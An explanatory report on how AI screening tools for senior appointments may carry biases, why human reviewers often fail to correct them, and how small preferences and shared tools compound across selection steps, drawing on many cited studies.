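*Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked models to name 50 scholars in a given field, to look for disparities by gender, race and country. They repeated each request at three times of day because the answers can vary. An official who asks only once sees one of several possible lists, so a candidate could be left out by chance.

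*Who Gets Named* (2026) found that, among models that draw on outside sources for their answers, the type of source a model cites predicts whether it names an individual. A deputy who runs a large agency well but rarely appears in the sources a model uses might never be named. The study also found that checking answers against a prepared roster of people caught only 0.5% of the naming, so an auditor who looks only for expected candidates could miss nearly everyone the model suggests.

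Tests of AI in academic peer review show that models can favor high-status people. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) gave models the same papers with different author details. Models gave a higher rating to the author with a long publication record in roughly 20% to 50% of comparisons, depending on the model, and rarely did the reverse. Moving the author to a lower-ranked institution turned 7.9% of accepted papers into rejections. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites a similar experiment on more than 1,000 economics papers, in which models could tell good papers from bad but still gave higher ratings when they saw the names of top male authors or elite institutions.

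This preference is the most likely to carry over to senior candidates, whose files are full of famous institutions and job titles. Pagan and colleagues also note, from earlier work on hiring, that improvements on race and gender have not extended to educational background. But a candidate's past posts are better evidence of ability than a university's name is of a paper's quality, so it's harder to tell when a model gives them too much weight. A model trained on outcomes may also have the opposite preference. The algorithm for choosing directors that Erel and colleagues tested favoured people with fewer board seats, because shareholders had given such directors more support.

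### Are models less biased than people?

On some measures, screening models show less racial bias than human employers. In an experiment that Gao and colleagues used as their benchmark, researchers sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. Employers contacted applicants with distinctively white names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names, after adjusting for employer and occupation. GPT-5.4-mini favoured Black names by 0.14 points, a much smaller gap that was not statistically significant.

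The comparison isn't exact, because how much a gap matters depends on how many people are accepted. In an older experiment, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points meant white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks, since few applicants got any. The same gap would matter far less if a model accepted most applicants. Gao and colleagues did not limit how many candidates a model could accept, and Karvonen and Marks found that asking for only the top 10% could make a gap reappear.

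People also react to things, such as looks, that a model reading only text can't see. Keita and colleagues cite a review of hiring experiments which found that discrimination against older, disabled and less attractive applicants was at least as severe as ethnic discrimination. A text-only model can still work out an applicant's age from a graduation date, and Bone and colleagues found that post-training often made age bias worse.

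Whether a model improves on people depends on the trait, the model and how an organisation sets it up. In the hiring data that Li and colleagues studied, one algorithm would have selected fewer Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews than the human recruiters did, and another would have selected far more. There is no similar human benchmark for the most powerful posts. Researchers can test how companies hire accountants by sending them invented résumés, but the people who choose generals would know that an invented candidate didn't exist.

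## Does a human final decision correct the tool?

Nearly every institution that uses these tools says a person makes the final decision. DCSA promises that people will be responsible for its trust decisions, and JPMorgan's staff can override their voting rules. A person could correct a model's preference by noticing it, disagreeing with it and having another candidate to choose. In experiments, people often fail to do this, although how closely they follow an AI's advice varies a lot. The experiments below concern ordinary jobs and loans, not the selection of ministers, generals or company boards.

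### Choosing candidates with biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the US to choose candidates for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to construction manager. They recruited the participants online, and most had little or no hiring experience. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five men's résumés and pick three for interview. Names and student groups on the résumés indicated that two of the men were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The researchers matched these four on quality. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. They also dropped some because of an error in the recommendations, leaving 1,526 rounds.

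Since participants had to pick three people, they had to favour one group by two to one. In the first round they had no advice. In the other three they saw simulated AI recommendations, which were balanced, moderately biased or completely one-sided. These are the estimated results for the high-status jobs:

| Simulated advice | How often the advice favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
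|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Recommended only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Recommended no white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants followed the advice almost as closely for low-status jobs.

The result is open to doubt because the four qualified men were equally good, so participants lost nothing by letting the AI break the tie. They might have resisted if it had recommended the unqualified man, but it never did. Ties are still the case that matters for senior posts, because most people on a final shortlist are well qualified.

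Little reduced the effect, and hiring experience made no detectable difference. Participants who called the advice unimportant resisted it when it matched racial stereotypes about the job, and their choices moved by only 4 percentage points on average. But when equally extreme advice went against the stereotypes, their choices moved by 49 points, perhaps because they resisted only the bias they recognised.

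Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. They then chose candidates who went against the stereotype up to 13 points more often. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that bias training helps.

### Do professional recruiters do better?

In a larger experiment, professionals followed AI advice much less closely, but it still changed whom they chose. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well in an earlier task. One group had no AI, another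 had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" model that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair model and the generic one about equally. They tended to favour women without AI, showed no such tendency with the fair model, and favoured men with the generic one. A tool can therefore change who gets selected even if reviewers go against it nearly half the time.

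The professionals also overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences, and most would have earned more by following the AI. So overriding the tool doesn't always correct it. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, cites similar evidence from 15 service-sector firms, where more frequent exceptions by managers were associated with worse hires.

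Experience can even make reviewers worse at correcting the tool. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 résumés for a software job that required mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had the applicants' maths scores, so he could tell which choices were right. Recruiters with a better AI made less accurate choices than those with a worse one. They spent less time on each résumé and more often simply took the recommendation. This result came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

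Dell'Acqua explains it with a simple model. Suppose being right is worth 1 to the reviewer, and checking a file always reveals the right answer but takes effort equivalent to losing C. Checking then gives her 1 − C, while following the AI gives her the probability that it is right. She will check only if the candidate's chance of being good, given the AI's signal, is between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, she checks a candidate with a 60% chance of being good but not one with a 95% chance. As the AI improves, she checks fewer files and misses the cases where its signal is strong but wrong. A tool with a reputation for accuracy, like the Army's AutoCSL, may get less scrutiny for the same reason.

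Recruiters may not notice how much they rely on AI. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) reports interviews with 22 US recruiters who used generative AI. Most felt they made the decisions, but one saw no need to double-check the candidates her AI filter had removed. Another said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of candidates that a bot had approved. A third passed AI summaries of interviews to hiring managers and said people very rarely looked at the transcripts. Some recruiters used AI to write the job criteria and scoring sheets, so AI had influenced their judgement before they saw a candidate.

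The researchers messaged 560 people to find 19 of these recruiters, and found the other three through an acquaintance and referrals, so we can't infer from the interviews how common such habits are. One recruiter also described AI correcting her judgement. She had not wanted to hire an applicant whom a colleague already knew, but changed her mind after ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant and she saw that the applicant had done well on the work tests.

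### The names left off the list

Participants in these experiments could see every candidate, but a minister or board usually chooses from a shortlist that the tool has already shaped.

Suppose 200 equally good candidates apply to run a regulator, 100 from the civil service and 100 from business. A model shortlists eight civil servants and two business people. A minister with no preference between the two groups then has an 80% chance of appointing a civil servant. To restore the even odds of the original pool, she would have to be four times as likely to choose each business candidate on the list as each civil servant, and she has no reason to do that unless she knows that the model favored civil servants.

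The best evidence that people can correct a tool comes from a workplace where they could also search for candidates it had not recommended. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 recruitment jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each job, an AI recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could use or skip this list, then search the database themselves. They contacted about 23 people per job.

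Kaya and Bogers divided the selection rate for women by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates. On jobs where recruiters used the AI's list, automatically contacting its top recommendations would have given a ratio of 0.71. The recruiters' own choices from the list raised it to 0.79, and their further searches reached 0.88. On jobs where they skipped the list, their searches reached 0.81. Recruiters therefore removed part of the imbalance by reviewing the list, and more of it by searching beyond the list.

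Recruiters decided when to use the AI, so its use was not randomised, and some of the difference may come from the kinds of job involved. The ratios also cover everyone in the database, not just equally qualified people, and the company hid candidates' names and photos from recruiters.

For jobs in executive management and on boards, where about 75% of the CVs were from men, recruiters contacted women at 1.39 times the rate for men. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been compensating for the shortage of women. But the figure combines jobs with and without AI, and it counts messages sent, not appointments.

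### What should the reviewer see?

Reviewing the shortlist takes the least work of any check, but it catches only mistakes about the people on it, not omissions like those Army leaders corrected in AutoCSL's list.

Reviewing a random sample of rejected files can reveal such omissions. Suppose the tool rejects 190 of 200 candidates, and 19 of them deserved a place. A random sample of 20 rejected files would include two of the 19 on average, but about one sample in nine would include none of them. The check would work best if officials mixed these files with shortlisted ones and hid the AI's scores, since a reviewer who knows that a file failed may look for reasons to agree. The check still can't find people who never got onto the longlist.

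A reviewer could also judge each file before seeing the AI's score. This would record her own view and show whether she changed it after seeing the score. It would take up most of the time the tool was meant to save, so an institution might do it only for finalists and a random sample of the rest. There is little direct evidence on how well this works in hiring. The Danish recruiters got their most balanced results after seeing the AI's list, so seeing the AI's output first isn't always harmful.

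In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had people choose applicants using an AI dashboard. Those who learned that the system could make errors checked its advice more thoroughly, and people who checked more tended to choose better applicants. Reminding people that they were responsible for the decision did not increase checking, so making a named person accept responsibility may not lead to more careful review. Adding reviewers may not help either. In a flight-simulation study that the paper cites, crews were as prone to follow the automation as individuals were.

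### The US government's "principal basis" test

US federal agencies must take minimum precautions when they use "high-impact" AI, unless their own chief AI officer waives them. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's access to employment. AI used for screening, hiring or promotion counts as high-impact by default, but an agency can document why a particular use does not.

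On 27 August 2026 Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, explained how agencies should apply this rule. He writes in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) that AI output is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the record and that review justifies the decision. If officials merely ratify the output, it is high-impact even though a person signed the decision. He does not discuss political appointments or military command, but the same test could apply to them.

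The test is strong partly because it covers what justified the decision, not just whether a person approved it. Kupor also wants particular care over rejections. If an official merely restates the AI's reasons without checking them against the application, the agency should treat the use as high-impact. A score must be traceable to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers. These conditions would rule out the habits that some recruiters in Surati and colleagues' study described.

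The test also allows AI that helps people choose well. *Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments in which finalists chosen with information from AI interviews passed their final interviews about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. A rule that treated every such use as dangerous might lead agencies to return to choosing from résumés.

But a proper review takes time. Kupor expects officials to consider the whole application, including the source documents. At ten minutes each, 200 applications would take about 33 hours. He also warns agencies that not adopting AI may be making their hiring less efficient, and reminds them of a target to hire within 80 days on average. Officials under that pressure may skim the applications, and their agency avoids the extra precautions if it concludes that they reviewed the record properly.

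### What would prove an independent review?

The file could show which source documents the official opened, including those of rejected candidates, and what she concluded before she saw the AI's output. It could also record why she chose the last person on the shortlist over the first one left off. Reasons that cite the application would help, but a language model can write those too, so they don't prove that a person reviewed the application.

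Even an honest and detailed file might not reveal a model's preference, because the record can justify choosing any of several equally qualified candidates. Wilson and colleagues' participants could have given good reasons for picking any of the four qualified men, yet one-sided advice raised the share who favoured white candidates from 49% to 90%. Kupor wants officials to be able to reach the same result from the source documents alone, but many of these participants evidently would have chosen differently without the advice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) identifies a similar problem in EU law, where it is hard to show that an AI unduly influenced a reviewer if nobody knows what the unbiased decision would have been.

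An agency could get better evidence by giving each of many files to two officials, hiding the AI's output from one of them at random, and checking whether their choices differed in a consistent direction. If they didn't, the agency would have good grounds to say that its officials were deciding independently.

Some reviewers could probably pass such a test, especially if they had time, knew the tool's weaknesses and could search beyond its list. The experiments give little reason to assume they would pass otherwise. Senior officials might do better than recruiters because they often know the candidates and have their own firm views. But that knowledge would mainly help candidates they had already met, and it could restore the influence of personal connections that the tool was supposed to reduce.

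## How much can a small preference change who reaches the top?

Reviewers may correct only part of a model's preference, as the Danish recruiters did. The effect of what remains depends on how selective the process is, how many steps it has and how long the preference lasts. Simple arithmetic can separate these effects. All the numbers are illustrative, and the two groups of candidates are assumed to be equally able.

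### One cut

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 candidates each, and their scores follow the same bell curve. The model then adds 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) to every score in group A. This bonus is small enough that a random candidate from A would outscore a random candidate from B only about 56% of the time, instead of 50%.

| Share of B that passes | Passes from B | Passes from A | A's pass rate divided by B's |
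|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 579 | 1.16 |
| 10% | 100 | 140 | 1.40 |
| 1% | 10 | 17 | 1.67 |

The same bonus matters more when fewer people pass, because a bell curve thins out quickly towards the top. With a cut-off in the middle, the bonus helps 79 more people from A pass, in addition to the 500 who would have passed anyway. With a 1% cut-off, it helps only about seven more pass, but just ten would have passed without it. Selection for senior posts is usually closer to the strict cut-offs at the bottom of the table.

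A model can favour group A at the top even if it gives both groups the same average score. Suppose A's scores are spread 10% more widely, perhaps because the model gives very high or very low scores to people with conventional careers and middling scores to people whose careers it can't assess well. The two groups would pass equally often if the cut-off were at the average. But at a cut-off high enough that only 1% of B passes, A would pass about 1.7 times as often, which is similar to the effect of the bonus.

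### Several cuts in a row

If A passes each step r times as often as B, and there are k steps, an equal pool ends up like this:

A's final share = r^k / (r^k + 1)

With r = 1.1 and k = 5, r^k is about 1.61 and A's final share is about 62%. A would make up 52% of those who passed the first step, which would hardly look suspicious. If human reviewers halved A's advantage at every step (r = 1.05), A's final share would be 56%.

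The formula assumes that A gets a new advantage at each step, but often it won't, because officials may use one score twice. Suppose half of B passes the first cut and a fifth of those pass the second. If both cuts use the same score with the 0.2 bonus, A gets through 1.4 times as often as B, the same as in a single cut that 10% of B passes. If the second cut uses a fresh score with a fresh bonus, A gets through 1.5 times as often.

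One screening step can also worsen the bias from another. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) cites research in which small disparities grew because models relied on or reinforced earlier outputs. This might happen if one model summarised candidates' files and another scored the summaries.

### Simulated companies and a real department

The best-known demonstration of this kind of accumulation is a computer simulation by Martell, Lane and Emrich (1996), which Valian (2000) describes in *The Advancement of Women in Science and Engineering*. The simulated company had eight levels, each starting with equal numbers of men and women. A bias towards men explained 1% of the variance, which for two groups of equal size is equivalent to the bonus of 0.2 standard deviations described above. Once the whole staff had turned over, the top level was 65% male. The simple formula gives the same result if men win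 each of the seven promotions only about 1.09 times as often as women.

*Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process* (Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald, 2024) repeated the simulation and found that its result depended on rather special conditions. The bias had to stay constant through decades of typical promotion cycles, while people left at random and at a low, steady rate. The effect was smaller when more people left, or when leaving depended more on performance. Differences in the spread of men's and women's ratings often mattered more than differences in their averages, which fits the example of the wider spread.

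Armies and diplomatic corps fit these conditions better than companies that hire their executives from outside. They promote slowly from within, so a preference can affect the same people many times. It has fewer chances to do so in a company that hires from outside, though it could still affect the search.

In *Simulating Gender Stratification*, Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich (2007), two of whom worked on the original study, simulated companies with 757 to 27,531 managers. Women tended to keep a larger share of the upper levels in smaller companies, where people faced fewer contests for promotion and usually fewer rivals in each. Adding random one-year delays to women's careers, on top of a bias that explained 5% of the variance, barely changed the results. This suggests that a single setback, such as a slow clearance, may matter less than a small disadvantage at every promotion.

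A simulation shows what follows from its assumptions, and real promotions can go the other way. *Investigating the glass ceiling*, a 1990s study by Powell and Butterfield, examined promotions to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of US career officials, in one cabinet-level department. They had expected women to be at a disadvantage, but gender worked in women's favour. Whether the applicant already worked in the hiring department mattered most. This was only one department, but if the preference for insiders is that strong elsewhere, it could outweigh a small preference in a screening model, at least where the model doesn't decide which insiders get considered.

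### How quickly the people in office change

A preference affects only new appointments, so the mix of people in office changes gradually:

A's share next year = (1 − d)S + dp

Here S is A's share of the posts today, d is the fraction of office-holders who leave each year, and p is A's share of their replacements. Suppose A starts with half the posts, a tenth of office-holders leave each year, and 62% of newcomers come from A. After one year A's share is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 62%, or 51.2%. It reaches about 58% after ten years and 61% after twenty, and never goes above 62%.

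Half of the total change happens in about six and a half years, or about three with 20% turnover. Quick turnover makes the effect of a preference show up sooner, but it also lets an institution recover sooner once it fixes the problem.

The delay is longer if the tool screens people for positions below the top. The officers whom AutoCSL invited in 2023 are still years away from being able to run the Army. By then the Army may have replaced the algorithm, but it will still be choosing its generals from officers the algorithm screened.

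The formula also assumes that people from both groups leave at the same rate. If 8% of A and 12% of B left each year, A's share would settle at about 71%, even though only 62% of newcomers came from A. Continuous vetting could have this effect if its false alerts fell mostly on one group and pushed some of that group's members out.

### When office-holders shape the next selection

So far, p has stayed at 62% however many posts A holds. But office-holders often help to choose their successors, and an institution may retrain its model on the people it selected. Either could make p rise with S. A simple way to write this is:

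p = 0.62 + a(S − 0.5)

The number a measures the strength of the feedback. If a is 0.5, each 10-percentage-point increase in A's share of posts adds 5 percentage points to its share of newcomers. The table shows A's share of posts with the same 10% turnover.

| Feedback | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a = 0) | 58% | 61% | 62% | 62% |
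| Moderate (a = 0.5) | 60% | 65% | 72% | 74% |
| Strong (a = 0.8) | 61% | 70% | 88% | 100% |

After ten years the three cases are only three percentage points apart, although one is heading for 62% and another for complete dominance. An institution could therefore keep good records for a decade and still not know which path it was on.

Feedback also makes the effect last longer after the institution removes the model's preference, which changes the 0.62 in the formula to 0.5. Without feedback, half of A's excess share disappears in about six and a half years. With moderate feedback, this takes more than 13 years, because the people already selected keep choosing others like themselves.

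Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann (2025) studied this loop in *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback*. In their model, people who are hired join the committee that makes later hires. The committee sees a group's true value only after it has been multiplied by a weight that rises with the group's share of past hires.

In one test, the better group's true value was 0.6 and the weaker group's was 0.4, and each value was weighted by the group's share of past hires. Once the weaker group made up more than 60% of past hires, it looked like the better one. The researchers ran three standard learning algorithms for 20,000 hires each. When the committee started with a strong tilt towards the weaker group, all three were more likely than not to choose that group most of the time. They sometimes did so even when the initial tilt favoured the better group.

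Even if the committee knows its exact bias, dividing out the weight also magnifies random error for the groups it has rarely hired. Faw and colleagues proved that a simpler approach works nearly as well as any can. The committee hires from every group in turn and drops one only when the evidence against it is clear. The proof only holds for a large number of hires, so it is more useful to an army choosing junior officers than to a government choosing central bankers.

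Li and colleagues cite evidence both for and against the idea that people favour successors like themselves. In interviews for elite professional firms, recruiters favoured applicants who shared their hobbies, and one said of squash players, "Anyone who plays squash I love". But another study found that having women on a recruiting committee can hurt female applicants. The strength of the feedback may therefore depend on the trait, and for some traits the feedback could be negative.

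The evidence on retraining is also incomplete. The standard model that Li and colleagues tested kept learning from the results of the applicants it chose, provided the firm had interviewed them. It still chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had. Their comparison doesn't separate the effect of retraining from that of the original data, so it can't show that retraining made things worse. The same model also chose more women than the recruiters did, so retraining evidently doesn't push out every under-represented group.

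### When candidates stop applying

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which a selection process can also change who comes forward next time, until one group disappears from the candidate pool.

*Mathematical model of gender bias and homophily in professional hierarchies* (Clifton, Hill and colleagues, 2019) includes homophily, which here means that people are more willing to apply for a level where they see others like themselves. Suppose 40% of the people at one level are women, but men are twice as likely to apply for promotion because the level above is mostly male. Women then make up only 25% of the applicants, before anyone has judged them.

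Clifton and colleagues modelled professional hierarchies in which employers had a constant gender bias. Without homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself, the share of women at each level settled at a fixed value, and the imbalance was largest at the top. Weak homophily gave a similar result. With strong homophily, every level moved towards nearly all men or nearly all women, and the starting mix could determine which. After comparing the model with data from 16 professional hierarchies, they concluded that several fields might not reach gender balance without deliberate intervention.

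This matters most for posts that people apply for. An executive whom a search firm approaches doesn't need to apply, although she can still decline if nobody like her has ever held the job.

### What could stop the drift?

The arithmetic assumes that every step favours the same group. If one of the five steps favoured B by the same factor of 1.1, A's final share would fall from 62% to 57%. If two did, it would fall to 52%. Preferences are more likely to cancel out when the steps use different methods, such as a statistical model, an interview and a minister's own judgement, than when several steps use language models. Bone and colleagues point out that discrimination used to vary greatly from firm to firm, and warn that language models could spread the same biases across the whole labour market. The same biases could also recur across the steps of a single selection.

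Institutions also replace their tools. The OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues tested favored white names in 2023, slightly favored Black names by 2024, and favored neither by 2026. If a new model reversed the preference every two years, A's share of newcomers would alternate between 62% and 38%. With 10% turnover, A's share of posts would never reach 53%. The effect in the simulated companies depended on decades of constant bias, so such reversals are a serious problem for any forecast that projects one model's race or gender preference far into the future.

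But new models don't reverse every preference. Bone and colleagues found that post-training moved most of the models they tested in the same direction on age. A preference can also come from the institution's own criteria, which officials may paste into each new model unchanged. A statistical model trained on an army's old evaluations will probably learn much the same preferences each time, whoever supplies the software.

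Candidates will adapt too. If a model prefers its own writing, people can use it to write their applications, and the advantage shrinks as more of them do. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model's favoured style could become entrenched over repeated rounds of hiring, though they did not measure this. If it happened, candidates would all sound alike, but that need not change who gets the job. Adapting helps much less against a preference based on age or past career, because candidates can't change those. It may also reward people who find out what the model prefers, and they may not be the best at the job.

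Elections can interrupt the process more abruptly. A new US president often appoints people whom the previous administration would not have considered. If rival parties use tools with opposite preferences, the effects may partly cancel out as the parties alternate in power, although each party's pool of candidates could still narrow. Elections do less to correct selection for a career service, because its members stay on when the government changes.

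Competition gives companies a similar check. A firm that overlooks good executives may lose them to a rival and do worse. But an officer whom the army overlooks can't join a competing army, and a country with one energy regulator has no second one where a rejected candidate could show what they would have done.

### Do leaders' traits change what institutions do?

Simply comparing leaders can't settle this, because the places that choose one kind of leader usually differ in other ways too.

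India reserved a third of village council leaderships for women and chose the reserved councils at random. *Women as Policy Makers* (Chattopadhyay and Duflo, 2004) compared 265 councils in two states and found that those with reserved leaderships invested more in the public works that local women cared about most, such as drinking water. Because the councils were chosen at random, the difference is very likely due to the reservation and not to the kind of village that elects a woman.

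*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) examined national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Economic growth changed after these deaths by more than chance would explain, mainly in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints. This shows that individual leaders can matter a great deal, but not which of their traits matter.

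Neither study involved AI screening, and gender was closely tied to what people in the Indian villages needed from their council. Many traits a screening model might favor, such as a polished writing style, have no obvious link to policy, though trust in AI has a much clearer one. The effect also depends on how much discretion the post allows. A regulator with a six-year term and legal independence can act on her own views more freely than an official who carries out a minister's instructions.

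Majority voting can magnify the effect of a change in a body's membership. Suppose each seat on a nine-member board has an independent 62% chance of going to someone from A. A then has a 77% chance of holding a majority, compared with 50% if the seats were evenly contested. If A and B would vote differently on an important question, a preference too small to notice at any one step could let A win the vote more often than its share of seats suggests.

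## What happens when many institutions use the same tool?

A candidate whom one ministry's software undervalues can still apply to another ministry, but if both use the same software, the second application is much less likely to turn out differently. Researchers call it a monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop, when many institutions rely on the same screening model or on different models that make the same errors.

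Suppose a candidate applies for ten posts and has an 80% chance of failing the screening for each. If the ten screenings are independent, her chance of failing all of them is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If all ten rely on one shared judgment, that chance is 80%. She passes two of the ten on average in either case, but with the shared judgment she passes all of them or none.

This can happen even if the tool is not biased against any group. It might misread an unusual career, such as one that went from the navy to a charity to a bank.

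If a tool favours one group, sharing it makes the whole government more lopsided. For example, ten departments of equal size might each use a tool that gives 62% of posts to one of two equally able groups, with a coin toss deciding which group each tool favours. If the departments use separate tools, the preferences mostly cancel out, and each group gets between 45% and 55% of all posts about nine times in ten. If they share one tool, the favoured group always gets 62%.

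Some institutions already share services for screening people for senior positions. Many US agencies use the eVetting service for simpler vetting cases, and many investors follow the same two proxy advisers. In ordinary hiring, more than three in five Fortune 100 companies and most of the largest federal agencies used the same supplier, HireVue, in 2023 (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, 2026). But a supplier may build a different model for each client, so these figures don't show that the clients all reject the same people.

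### How a better tool can lead to worse appointments

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared tool can make the overall result worse even if it judges people better than the panels it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

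In an invented example, two regulators each need a new head, and one candidate is far better than the rest. A regulator's own panel has a 70% chance of recognising her, and the algorithm has an 85% chance. If either fails to recognise her, it ranks her near the bottom. A coin toss decides which regulator chooses first.

| Methods used | Each regulator's chance of appointing her | Chance that one of them does |
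|---|---|---|
| Two panels | 45.5% each | 91% |
| Algorithm for both | 42.5% each | 85% |
| One of each | 55.3% with the algorithm, 40.3% with the panel | 95.5% |

Each regulator improves its own chances by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does. So both choose it, and the country is less likely to get its best candidate than if both had kept their weaker panels. This is because two panels give her two separate chances to be recognized, while a shared algorithm gives her only one. The country would do best if one regulator used the algorithm and the other kept its panel, but each would rather be the one using the algorithm.

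This doesn't happen with every tool. If the algorithm recognised her 95% of the time, sharing it would beat using two panels. The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated were mostly small. In a case with three firms and four candidates, the average quality of those hired was about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with human evaluators. In another case, the loss was about 4%. The result also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Under one standard mathematical model of rankings, there is always some level of accuracy at which a better shared algorithm does harm, but under another, sharing makes no difference.

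Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) later proved, in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, that when each firm picks its source of advice selfishly, the total quality of the people hired is at least half of what the best use of those sources would give. They find this reassuring, and since half is the worst case, most losses should be much smaller. But the proof assumes, roughly, that every source is more likely than not to rank any two candidates in the right order. A tool that consistently ranks a certain kind of able person below weaker people breaks this assumption, which weakens the guarantee and in extreme cases removes it.

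### Many employers, and a fixed number of posts

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) argues that variety can matter much more when there are many employers. Suppose Alice is a stronger candidate than Bob, but any single employer has a 25% chance of rating Bob higher. Each needs to impress only one employer to get a job, so only their highest ratings count. With enough independent employers, Alice's highest rating will almost certainly beat Bob's. Together the employers hire nearly all the best people, even though each judges poorly and they share no information. If they all use one shared rating, Bob has a 25% chance of coming out ahead however many employers there are.

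This depends on very large errors being rare. *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (2024), a companion paper by the same researchers, shows that when extreme errors are common enough, selection based on independent judgments becomes random. This is probably because the people hired are those whom somebody has wildly overrated. That could well happen with senior posts, where a charming candidate can badly mislead one board. The result for many employers also applies better to company directors, who can join any of thousands of boards, than to generals, who can serve in only one army.

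The ten-post example ignores the fact that institutions usually have a fixed number of posts to fill. If they all want the same people, most of them have to go further down the list. Peng and Garg found that a shared tool therefore leaves as many applicants without a job as independent judgments do, though not the same applicants. Those who get offers are better off, because they tend to get several and can choose among them.

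Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, illustrate this with three candidates for two jobs. If every ranking is equally likely, a given candidate has a one in three chance of missing out, whether both jobs are filled from one shared ranking (two of the six possible rankings) or from separate rankings (12 of the 36 possible pairs). Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper, but here he and Hedden conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. They add that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and correct.

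Hedden and Raghavan's argument works well against the claim that shared tools leave more people unemployed. It is less reassuring about positions of power, where it matters which people get the posts. They accept that independent judgments can bring in more information, provided the separate tools are about as good as the shared one. Some screening also applies a fixed standard with no fixed number of places. An agency granting security clearances, for example, doesn't relax its rules because too few people have passed, so the figures of 11% and 80% could apply almost directly.

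### Four million applications to one supplier

The best evidence from real use comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who obtained records from the hiring-software company pymetrics. The records cover 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database, so applicants did well if they played like those employees. The models recommended 58% of applicants on average. The researchers counted the rest as rejected, since employers with thousands of applications were unlikely to look at them.

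Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, only about 21 (4%) failed at all ten. The figure for four positions is more reliable because it covers about 35,700 people, of whom 10% failed at all four. If every position had independently rejected 42% of its applicants, only about 3% would have failed at all four. The researchers used a more careful baseline, based on the actual rejection rates of the positions people chose. For every number of applications from two upwards, more people failed at every position than this baseline predicted.

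Reused results probably explain part of the excess. The company stored each person's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days, so one bad session could count against an applicant at several employers. In addition, 42 models screened applicants for more than one employer.

However, separate recruiters would also tend to reject the same people if those people were weaker candidates, and the researchers had no independent measure of ability. They compared their results with an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), who sent 83,000 made-up applications to large US companies. Rejections in that experiment closely matched what independent decisions would produce. But its designers tried to make the invented applicants equally appealing, so there were few weak candidates for employers to agree on rejecting. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than it seems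 that shared software causes the same people to be rejected.

The results were more hopeful in a simulation where 495 of the models assessed 939 real applicants. Every applicant passed at least 52 of the models, but people apply for far fewer than 495 jobs. When applicants were limited to positions connected to those they had chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

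The study also found larger racial disparities in some positions than in the overall figures. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. These gaps are too small to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines, which apply when the impact ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant. But among positions with enough data, 10.6% met both criteria for Black applicants and 5.3% did for Asian applicants. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people, respectively. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most-recommended group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have passed.

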